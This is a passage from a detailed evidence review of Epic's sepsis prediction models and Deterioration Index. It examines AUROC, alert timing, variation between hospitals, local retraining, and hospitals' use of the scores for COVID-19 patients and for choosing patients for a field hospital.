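| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The time the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| The first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC ranged from very good to no better than chance, even though the patients came from one hospital and the model never changed. Epic's advertised range of 0.76 to 0.83 falls between the values in the first two rows. A difference in timing could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Epic's figure and Michigan's without any dataset shift.

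In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of the four orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before. A test that counts predictions made up until the patient meets the criteria, as the 2021 study did, therefore still credits the model with some predictions made after a doctor had begun to act.

The design of the model may have made this worse, because antibiotics are among its inputs. If their coefficient is positive, ordering them raises the patient's score, and the software then warns the doctor about a patient they have just treated. Epic did try to predict sepsis earlier, using a target that Tarabichi's slides place six hours before the clinician's sepsis-specific order. But a doctor who suspects an infection may well prescribe antibiotics before then, so the inputs could still have included treatment decisions.

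Taken literally, the figure of 0.47 means the model ranked patients with sepsis slightly below those without. A likely reason is that the comparison gave the two groups unequal amounts of time. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within about five hours of admission, whereas a patient with no infection might stay for days and have many more chances to produce one high score. Less information was also available early on, with a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria.

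To check this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the decline therefore reflects how hard it is to predict sepsis early. Epic's model declined more steeply, which fits the idea that it relied on clinicians' own suspicions.

### Late alerts at other hospitals

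Results from Texas also suggest that alerts often came too late to help. Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments during 2023. The model flagged 7,183 visits, of which 2,253 (about 31%) involved sepsis. Over the whole visit, it flagged 41% of sepsis cases. But when the researchers counted only alerts within six hours of sepsis onset, sensitivity dropped to 14.7% and positive predictive value to 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts gave no advance notice.

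Older, simpler tools can flag sepsis sooner than Epic's model. One health system with five hospitals compared the model with three standard checklists, using patients from 2019 and 2020. SIRS counts signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, SOFA grades the failure of six organ systems, and qSOFA is a three-item bedside version of SOFA. PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare* reports that Epic's score, at a threshold of 8, turned positive a median of 68 minutes after the study's starting time for each sepsis case. The median was 7 minutes for SIRS, 28 for SOFA and 74 for qSOFA.

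Epic's model did better on balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Epic emphasised this result in its reply to Becker's Hospital Review. Epic also said that each organisation chooses its own threshold, that this study used one several points higher than most organisations do, and that a lower threshold would give earlier alerts.

Epic's two replies about thresholds are each correct, but together they show how little room hospitals had to adjust the threshold. According to Epic, the Michigan researchers' threshold of 6 was low enough to suit only a team willing to check many patients. At a threshold several points higher, the alerts came late. A hospital could choose between these problems by changing the threshold, but avoiding both would have required a model that ranked patients better.

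### Variation between hospitals

A nine-hospital study published in 2023 shows how much the model's accuracy depended on where it ran. The study covered more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary from IHPI, a health-policy institute at the University of Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the individual hospitals' results from the researchers and reported them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The results are arranged here by how common sepsis was.

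| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model was least accurate at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where it was little better than chance. It also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or multiple illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, which would also explain the low specificity that Tuttle and colleagues found among older patients at Tufts. They conclude that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, which would mean that the hospitals with the most sepsis gain the least.

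The pattern holds less well in the middle of the table, where the model did much worse at Hospital H than at three hospitals with more sepsis. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from the effects of cancer and other illnesses, which tend to be common at the same hospitals. The study period also covers the worst of the pandemic. But even at the best of the nine hospitals, the model's AUROC was below the bottom of Epic's range.

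Patel and colleagues, at Northwell Health in New York, later combined all the published evidence they could find on Epic's prediction tools. Their search, up to August 2025, found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The first sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the interval Epic reported lies entirely above that range. Epic's intervals were also entirely above the pooled ones for its models of unplanned readmission, where the difference was small (0.73 reported by Epic against 0.70 pooled), and of the risk of death within a year (0.89 against 0.76). The Epic Deterioration Index had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, which was closer to Epic's figure.

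Only three of the 22 studies concern this model, so the sepsis estimate rests on less evidence than those totals suggest. They are the 2021 Michigan study, the nine-hospital study, and the one by Kamran and colleagues. The 2021 study and Kamran's come from the same Michigan hospital, and the months covered by the 2021 study fall entirely within those covered by Kamran's, so the analysis counts many patients twice. This makes little difference to the result, since the plain average of the nine hospitals in the table is also about 0.65.

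The average is a poor guide for a particular hospital. Patel and colleagues estimate that chance cannot explain 99.7% of the variation between sites. With tens of thousands of patients at each site, even trivial differences would produce a high percentage, but the range across sites, from 0.54 to 0.72, is not trivial. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such a model silently first, pay for proper local validation and continued monitoring, and consider adapting the model to their own patients.

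Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies had largely tested first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise. For sepsis, the first point is right, since all three studies tested the old version. The current version can be adapted to each site, and Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for it at four health systems. But the Texas emergency departments were still using the old version throughout 2023, the year after Epic released the new one, so its accuracy still mattered for their patients.

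### A randomised trial with a better result

The strongest evidence in the model's favour comes from MetroHealth, a public safety-net system in Cleveland, whose staff first ran the model silently for nine months. Among emergency patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection, a score of 5 had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4% for identifying those who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care. These figures are not comparable with Michigan's, because MetroHealth counted only patients with suspected infection and used a different outcome. The more useful finding was that the alert came before the first antibiotics 53.6% of the time, so it could have sped up treatment in those cases.

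*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the model's alerts in one hospital's emergency department. From August to December 2019, the hospital divided adult emergency patients into two groups by the last digit of an internal identification number. In one group, an alert put a flag on the department's tracking board and notified a pharmacist. In the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. The analysis included 598 patients.

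| | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 |
| Died in hospital | 25 (8.0%) | 13 (4.6%) |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was not (p = 0.086) and could be due to chance. The two groups received antibiotics and fluids at similar rates, which eases the worry that alerts lead doctors to treat patients unnecessarily.

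Tarabichi told Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, that a validation study measures how well the model performs, whereas the trial tested whether physicians do better with it. A mediocre model can help if it brings a few patients to a clinician's attention sooner. It can also fail to help, as in a study by Burgin and others, cited by Kamran and colleagues, in which the same model did not improve the time to antibiotics.

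It is unclear how much of MetroHealth's benefit came from the prediction. After a doctor had ordered antibiotics, patients in the alert group received them in a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 0.7 hours in the other group. A pharmacist expecting the order could explain that difference, but a risk score alone could not. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the director described the result as people, process and technology working together. According to the same interview, MetroHealth ended the trial early because the workflow was so effective. Trials that stop early for good results tend to exaggerate the benefit, and this one covered a single emergency department whose staff could see which patients had a flag.

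### What hospitals could have changed

MetroHealth kept Epic's coefficients and used a threshold within Epic's range. It used the alerts only in the emergency department, measured the model on its own patients, and included a pharmacist in the response, all choices that Epic had left to customers. Limiting alerts to emergency patients cannot fully explain MetroHealth's results, since the Texas hospitals did the same and had much poorer results on timing.

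Michigan also stayed within Epic's range, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases there. Using the product as supplied therefore didn't guarantee safety. The studies don't show how many patients were harmed, because a missed alert can harm a patient only if staff were relying on the software or had overlooked the illness themselves.

These studies also don't show that a hospital would have done better by changing the model without Epic's approval, because none of them tested such a change. The nearest thing to a homemade replacement is a simple model that Kamran and colleagues built at Michigan from the hospital's own records. They built it as a point of comparison and did not try to build the best possible model. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.62 for Epic's, and both models were close to chance before treatment began.

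## Did retraining the sepsis model at each hospital make it better?

With ESM v2, Epic began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before clinical use, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which drew on company documents. A hospital therefore departs from the developer's advice if it uses ESM v2 without retraining it. Epic had used a similar argument to defend the first version. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objection that the researchers who criticized the model had not calibrated it to their own patients, although ESM v1's fixed coefficients left them little to adjust except the threshold.

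The new model is also a different kind of formula, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110 and then whether the patient is over 65, and it ends in a number. The training software builds the trees one at a time, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)

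Here x is the patient's data, f₁ is the first tree and M is the number of trees. A higher total means a higher risk score. In a plain logistic regression like ESM v1, a fast pulse adds the same amount to every patient's total, whereas trees can give it more weight in some patients than in others. Epic began with 900 candidate variables and built the model from 66 features, according to Tuttle and colleagues.

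At Mass General Brigham, according to Dutta and colleagues, Epic fixed the type of model, its inputs, and its hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the number of trees. The hospitals matched the inputs to their own records and trained the model on visits from January to May 2023, so the questions in the trees and the numbers at their ends came from local patients' data. The silent trial used visits from March to August 2024, and the two groups did not overlap.

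### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Each health system had tuned ESM v2 on its own past patients. Once v2 was live, it triggered the alerts while ESM v1 kept scoring the same patients in the background, so the researchers could compare the two.

ESM v2 did better than the old version at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. At thresholds that found 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

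| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC of ESM v2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Differences between patients cannot explain the improvement, because both versions scored the same people. But two features of the test favoured ESM v2. First, the researchers identified cases using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Epic had designed ESM v2 to predict Sepsis-3 but had trained ESM v1 on a different target. Second, only ESM v2's alerts reached staff. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which Sepsis-3 counts as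 signs of suspected infection, so the alert could help create the case it is then credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues reply that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that hospitals kept the same workflow. This suggests that the alerts didn't change the number of cases, but they could still have changed which patients counted as cases.

The new version also warns earlier. At Michigan, ESM v1's predictions had been close to chance before treatment began. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, ESM v2's AUROC there fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. Across the four systems, the median lead time of correct alerts ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

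Dutta and colleagues' results are a little less clear. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, they found no decline when they excluded scores from after the first antibiotic or blood culture order. Excluding scores from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, but precision improved, which suggests that this restriction also changed which patients remained in the comparison.

Performance still varied between hospitals after local training. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that begin during a complicated hospital stay. Michigan and Oregon, where it performed worst, contributed only specialist referral hospitals.

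Part of the difference may come from how many easy cases each site included. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were by emergency patients who went home. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The median encounter at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours, so their AUROCs are probably high partly because they included many patients whom any reasonable model would rank as low risk. This would also help explain why ESM v1 had an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four systems but no more than 0.72 at any hospital in the earlier nine-hospital study.

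Retraining also gives each hospital its own scale of scores, so one hospital cannot use a threshold tested at another. False alarms remained common. Staff using the model to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. At Mass General Brigham, positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

### The first-hour rule

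Those results leave out many of the patients who arrived sick, because Wong and colleagues followed Epic's rule about first-hour scores and excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a complete blood count.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all cases found, at a nominal sensitivity of 60% | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

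The second row counts the excluded patients as missed. At Michigan, for example, finding 60% of the 69.9% of cases that remained means finding 42% of all cases. Across the four systems, the rule removed roughly 1,700 cases, or nearly a fifth.

The rule does not apply to ESM v1, but the researchers excluded the same patients from its results for consistency. The comparison is therefore fair to both models on the remaining patients, but it omits the patients for whom only the old version could produce a usable score. A hospital that upgrades and follows the rule loses those early scores, and nobody has shown whether they were useful.

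Acting on the early scores against the developer's instructions also carries a risk, because the developer trusts those scores least. At Tufts Medicine, where Tuttle and colleagues report no exclusion of early scores, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold of 25, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Some of those early alerts were surely correct, since 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours. But if a hospital mutes repeat alerts for eight hours, an alert from an erratic score in the first hour could suppress a better-founded alert in the fifth.

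A hospital can follow the rule and still reduce the problem by getting blood counts back sooner. Wong and colleagues note that health systems differ in how consistently they can draw and run the test within an hour. Emory lost only 9.8% of its sepsis cases to the rule, even though 72% of its cases began in the emergency department. Michigan lost 30.1%, with 39% beginning there. Until the blood count arrives, staff need another way to screen for sepsis, and they need to know that a missing alert is not evidence that a patient is free of it.

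### One score and three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham trained its copy of ESM v2 to predict Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues then checked the same scores against two other definitions that American hospitals use. SEP-1, from the federal programme that measures the quality of sepsis care, requires organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

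| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model building | Hospital quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
| Visits with sepsis, of 198,494 | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The last two rows use the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each definition.

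A hospital that uses the score to find SEP-1 cases changes the model's purpose, even if the software, patients and staff stay the same. In the earlier notation, y changes but f and x do not. At least 3,466 visits counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. An alert during one of those visits is correct if the aim is to treat Sepsis-3 cases early, but false if the aim is to find patients whose care will count towards the hospital's quality figures.

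Hospitals have a reason to use the score for quality reporting, because the government measures them on SEP-1. The model's AUROC is highest for SEP-1, but that alone doesn't show that the score suits quality reporting better than its original purpose. SEP-1 cases are less than half as common as Sepsis-3 cases, so a smaller share of the alerts would be correct. For the Adult Sepsis Event, now the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital mortality, the results are worse than for Sepsis-3 on every measure in the table. A hospital that wanted to use the score for either purpose would need a separate local validation, with its own threshold.

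### How much did local training contribute?

Local training was only one of the changes between ESM v1 and ESM v2. Epic also replaced the algorithm, adopted Sepsis-3 as the outcome, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. The comparison at four health systems measures the combined effect of all these changes. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the base model because every site had tuned its copy before going live.

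Part of the improvement probably came more from the redesign than from retraining. If a hospital had retrained ESM v1 with antibiotic orders still among the inputs, the model would have learned how those orders correlate with sepsis there, and it would have kept flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. Removing antibiotic orders from the inputs, or giving them less weight, addresses that problem with or without local data.

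Tufts Medicine ran the "global" version of ESM v2 without any local training. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 there, within the range for the four health systems that had tuned theirs. They used a simpler score for organ dysfunction, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an untuned copy of ESM v2 clearly can perform far better than ESM v1 usually did.

The closest comparison for Tufts is Mass General Brigham, which also treats patients in the Boston area. Both tests took place in 2024, and about 3% of encounters at each involved sepsis. The global version at Tufts found 62% of sepsis cases and flagged 12% of patients without sepsis. The retrained version at Mass General Brigham found 60% of cases and flagged about 7% of patients without sepsis. Retraining would be well worth the effort if it accounted for the whole difference. But differences between patients can easily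 outweigh whatever retraining adds, since the retrained version at Michigan flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, more than the global version at Tufts.

Results from a Duke University model suggest that some sepsis software can work in a new health system without retraining. Duke trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on its own records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports positive predictive values of 16% to 24% at 60% sensitivity, much like those of the locally tuned Epic model. A threshold of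 0.9 worked similarly at all four departments, finding between 52% and 58% of cases at each.

These figures do not show that Sepsis Watch is the better model. Summa's four departments belong to one organisation, so they probably differ from each other less than Michigan does from Emory. The test covered only patients who came through an emergency department, the setting where ESM v2 also did best at Mass General Brigham. Its definition of sepsis, based on signs of inflammation, a blood culture order and organ damage, resembles SEP-1, on which ESM v2 scored 0.94. The researchers left out anyone who met the criteria within an hour of arrival, so the test does not show that Sepsis Watch can help the patients whom Epic's first-hour rule excludes. Most of the researchers worked for Duke, which developed the model. Still, an AUROC above 0.9 in another state, on patients treated more than four years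 after those in the training data, is good evidence that local training is not always necessary. Valan and colleagues add that local training requires extra expertise, staff and computing equipment.

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of local data by keeping the type of model and the definition of sepsis constant and varying only the training. Their paper, *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, studied neural networks for intensive care using 216,536 stays from one Swiss database (HiRID) and two American ones (MIMIC-IV and eICU). The table gives AUROCs for one of their three types of network, comparing an imported model with models trained from scratch on local patients.

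| Tested on | Imported model, unchanged | Trained on 5% of local data | Trained on 20% | Trained on all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID (imported from MIMIC-IV) | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| MIMIC-IV (imported from HiRID) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| eICU (imported from HiRID) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training on all of the new site's data raised the AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.09. When trained on only 5% of that data, the local model was much worse than the imported one in two of the three tests. A hospital that trains a purely local model on too few patients can therefore end up with a less accurate warning system than the one it bought.

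The method of adaptation also mattered. With up to about 8,000 local stays, retraining the imported model on local data or pooling data from both sites worked best. Between 8,000 and 32,000, methods that statistically align the two sites' data gave the most stable gains. Fine-tuning, the usual method in earlier research, consistently did worse than the alternatives. This ranking may not hold for ESM v2, which is tree-based and covers the whole hospital. Published descriptions of how ESM v2 is localised also differ: Wong and colleagues call it fine-tuning, Dutta and colleagues call it local training, and Tuttle and colleagues describe a reweighting of the predictors.

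The warning about small amounts of data likely applies here too, and one way for small hospitals to get enough data is to pool it. Mass General Brigham trained one model on about 250,000 visits from its network. At its two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, the AUROC was 0.89, the same as for the whole network. Together, those two hospitals had only 102 sepsis cases during the trial, too few to train a reliable model of their own.

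Retraining may also become harder once alerts have been running for some time. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, warns that alerts may prompt staff to treat patients who never develop sepsis, and that any retraining must allow for this. The problem could also affect ESM v2, because all four systems in Wong and colleagues' study had previously used ESM v1 for live alerts. If their training records came from those years, ESM v2 learned partly from decisions that ESM v1 had influenced.

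Each hospital in these studies tested either the base or the retrained version of ESM v2, but not both. A silent trial of both versions on the same patients would show what local training adds.

### Adapting sepsis alerts for children

Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether ESM v2 improved patient outcomes. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing so, for a different product. It compares care before and after two emergency departments of a large children's health system introduced the product's alerts. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work, and the clinicians then called a short team meeting about the child.

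The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. Part of the drop may reflect how the researchers measured accuracy, because they used stricter measures that accounted for the hospital's threshold and the timing of alerts. They also cite local workflows, record-keeping and patients as possible reasons. Even so, children with sepsis received their first rapid dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average (p = 0.03). The mean time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

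Within 30 days, 45 of 741 children with sepsis died before the change and 52 of 1,114 died after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The departments also recorded sepsis in a larger share of visits after the change, 0.34% compared with 0.28%. If the alerts led staff to recognise milder cases, the death rate would have fallen without any additional child surviving. Other changes between 2021 and 2024 could also have affected the speed of care, and the study had no group of children treated without alerts during the later period for comparison. Kandaswamy and colleagues conclude that such models may help when hospitals adapt them to their own workflows. Their results are consistent with that and with the MetroHealth trial, in which a mediocre model and a well-organised response got antibiotics to patients sooner.

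Another children's hospital built its own model for a single decision. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model* covers children in the emergency department who had received a rapid dose of fluids and were about to go to intensive care, but had not yet received antibiotics. The hospital trained and tested the model on 5,534 encounters. The model's AUROC for critical sepsis was 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a vendor's sepsis model on the same task. In a silent trial on another 1,058 encounters, it detected 85% of cases with a specificity of 60%.

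The comparison puts the vendor's model at a disadvantage. Children whom staff had recognised early, perhaps because of an alert, would usually have had antibiotics already and so would not have been in the test. The vendor's model therefore had to rank the difficult cases that remained, a narrower task than general sepsis screening. The hospital had a good reason to build a separate tool for that task, but the result doesn't show that its model would do better on all the children who arrive at the hospital.

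## What happens when a deterioration score is used for something new?

Unlike Epic's sepsis models, which predict one illness, the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) predicts decline from any cause, so hospitals can easily find new uses for it. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the risk that a patient will soon die or need resuscitation, intensive care or a rapid response team (emergency staff who come to the bedside). *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) gives the period as the next 12 to 38 hours. Epic developed the score using data from more than 130,000 hospitalisations at three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016.

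*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula as an ordinal logistic regression, related to the one behind ESM v1. It combines 31 measurements, including age, vital signs, nurses' assessments and laboratory results, and Epic's software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. The formula uses only the latest value of each measurement, so a single odd reading can change the score sharply. Hospitals receive a list of the inputs and a rough idea of how much each one matters. Two physicians writing in Undark (2021) objected that they could not examine the underlying data and calculations.

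Epic has described the score's purpose only in broad terms. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) presents the score as a way to direct clinicians' attention to the patients who need it most. An Epic developer said in KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine* that the score helps clinicians make treatment decisions and "is not a substitute for their judgment". Almost any use by a doctor or nurse fits those descriptions, so they don't help a hospital tell when it has gone beyond the evidence. Asking what the hospital has changed is more useful.

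| What changes | Example | What the hospital needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The patients | Scoring people with COVID-19 | Whether the score still ranks them correctly, and which threshold suits them |
| The decision | Using low scores to choose patients for a field hospital | How often low scores are wrong, and what each error costs |
| The response | Adding a bedside review when the score reaches 65 | Whether patients do better with the review than without it |

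In the earlier notation, using the score on new patients changes Q, while using it for a new decision changes the loss function and sometimes the outcome y. Responding to the score in a new way changes what happens to patients afterward.

### COVID-19 patients in 2020

None of the patients in Epic's development data had COVID-19. Epic encouraged hospitals to use the EDI for the disease, so those that did were not overriding the developer. In May, Epic (2020) reported that 21 organisations were using the score for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and that a study from six health systems had found it effective. The company told KFF Health News that it had validated the score with data from those 16,000 patients. Using the score on those patients did not in itself validate it, and Epic had not published any research that outsiders could check.

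Hospitals had practical reasons not to wait for testing. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold, according to Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*. The EDI was already part of its records software. Normally a hospital would test such a tool on hundreds of patients, refine it and then adjust its care practices, according to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), which summarizes STAT's reporting. Doctors felt they could not spend months on this while patients were deteriorating within hours. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, called the early use of the score "pandemic exceptionalism". But UC San Francisco, Duke and Dignity Health told Reuter that they had used no risk-prediction models in their pandemic response.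 Duke's chief officer for data quality doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would still suit the next month's.

Michigan could run a first check quickly because it had been calculating the EDI silently for all hospital patients since late 2018. Singh and colleagues tested the score on everyone admitted with COVID-19 between 9 March and 20 May 2020, apart from those who went straight to intensive care and a few other groups. Of the 392 hospitalisations in the study, 103 (26%) led to intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. The AUROC was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84).

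The doctors on the research team then looked for thresholds that could guide care. A score of 68.8 or more picked out 14% of the hospitalisations, and 74% of those ended in one of the bad outcomes. The score would have flagged about 54 patients, 40 of them correctly, and missed 63 others who deteriorated. The median warning time was 24 hours, but a quarter of the correct warnings came less than an hour and a half before the outcome. A high score was therefore a good reason to watch a patient closely, but staff could not treat a lower score as reassurance.

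*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, another Michigan study, provides the best evidence on whether the new disease itself harmed accuracy. It tested the EDI on patients with and without COVID-19 and found an AUROC of about 0.80 in both groups. But 20.6% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of the others. Singh and colleagues' figures imply a specificity of about 95% at a score threshold of 68.8. If sensitivity and specificity were the same among ordinary ward patients, only about 26% of alerts would be correct, compared with 74% for COVID-19 patients. The new use probably made each alert more likely to be correct because the new patients deteriorated much more often.

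As with the sepsis scores, one hospital's thresholds did not carry over to another. Parkview Health, one of the systems in Epic's announcement, found that 75% of COVID-19 patients with scores in its "middle zone" eventually went to intensive care. At Michigan, only patients with the highest scores faced a similar risk. The two health systems may have drawn their zones differently or moved patients to intensive care for different reasons. Either way, a Parkview doctor who took "middle" to mean moderate risk would have badly underestimated the danger to these patients.

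Another COVID-19 test had a much worse result. Patel and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.63 for the 500 patients in *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. That study used the highest score in each four-hour interval, while Singh and colleagues used scores from the whole stay, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Accuracy may also differ between groups of patients within a hospital. Singh and colleagues found no sign that the score worked worse for Black patients, but their sample of 392 patients was too small to rule it out. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) covered 13,737 patients in Minnesota and found that the score performed worse for those who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. A hospital that extends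 a score to new patients needs a silent trial with enough bad outcomes to check the threshold, and ideally enough to check it for each large group it serves.

### Choosing patients for a field hospital

Michigan also considered using the EDI, which doctors usually used to find patients who needed more attention, to find patients who could be given less. The health system planned a field hospital at an indoor running track for patients who were stable but still needed hospital care, and doctors would look for low scores when deciding whom to send.

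Singh and colleagues tested this on 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated, of whom 55 (19%) later did. The highest score from the first 48 hours predicted which patients would deteriorate with an AUROC of only 0.65, compared with 0.79 in the main analysis. The disease, hospital and software were the same, but this analysis excluded patients who had gone home or deteriorated early, who were presumably among the easiest to classify. It also used scores from the first two days to predict deterioration over the rest of the stay.

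Among patients whose score had never exceeded 37.9, 90% avoided a bad outcome, compared with 81% of all 286 patients. Choosing patients by the score would have roughly halved the risk of sending someone who later deteriorated, from 19% to 10%.

The size of this low-risk group is uncertain. The paper reports 14 patients, or 13%, but 14 is only 5% of 286. At the reported sensitivity of 91%, about 5 of the 55 patients who deteriorated stayed below the threshold. If those 5 were 10% of the group, it contained about 50 people. In that case, the hospital could have moved 50 patients to the running track and would have expected 5 of them to deteriorate there, away from an intensive care unit.

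"Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so," said Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's clinical intelligence committee. He said the hospital would have considered it if patients had far exceeded capacity, which never happened. Both positions are reasonable. When beds are free, a little extra space doesn't justify a 10% risk of deterioration. If there were three patients for every bed, the hospital would have to move somebody, and it would be more useful to compare the score with the doctors' own choices. The study did not measure how well doctors could identify stable patients without the score, so we can't tell from it whether the EDI would have done better. Evidence for using a score in a new decision should include that comparison.

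Even a developer's intended use can apply a prediction to the wrong decision. Reuter describes a tool that several hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed, and Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, found that the results were biased against Black patients. Hospitals that followed the developers' instructions would have reproduced the bias. Testing how well the tool predicted cost would not have revealed the bias, because the problem was using cost to decide who needed help.

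Sometimes researchers change both the patients and the outcome. *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* (2025) tested whether the EDI predicts death within 48 hours among cancer patients in intensive care, many of whom have already suffered the deterioration that the score is meant to predict. The current score was associated with death, averaging 62.6 among those who died and 53.5 among those who survived. The 24-hour score barely separated the groups, with averages of 43.4 and 40.9, while scores within each group typically varied by about 13 points. From this study alone, a hospital could not tell whether the change in patients or the change in outcome caused the weak separation.

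### Comparisons with other warning scores

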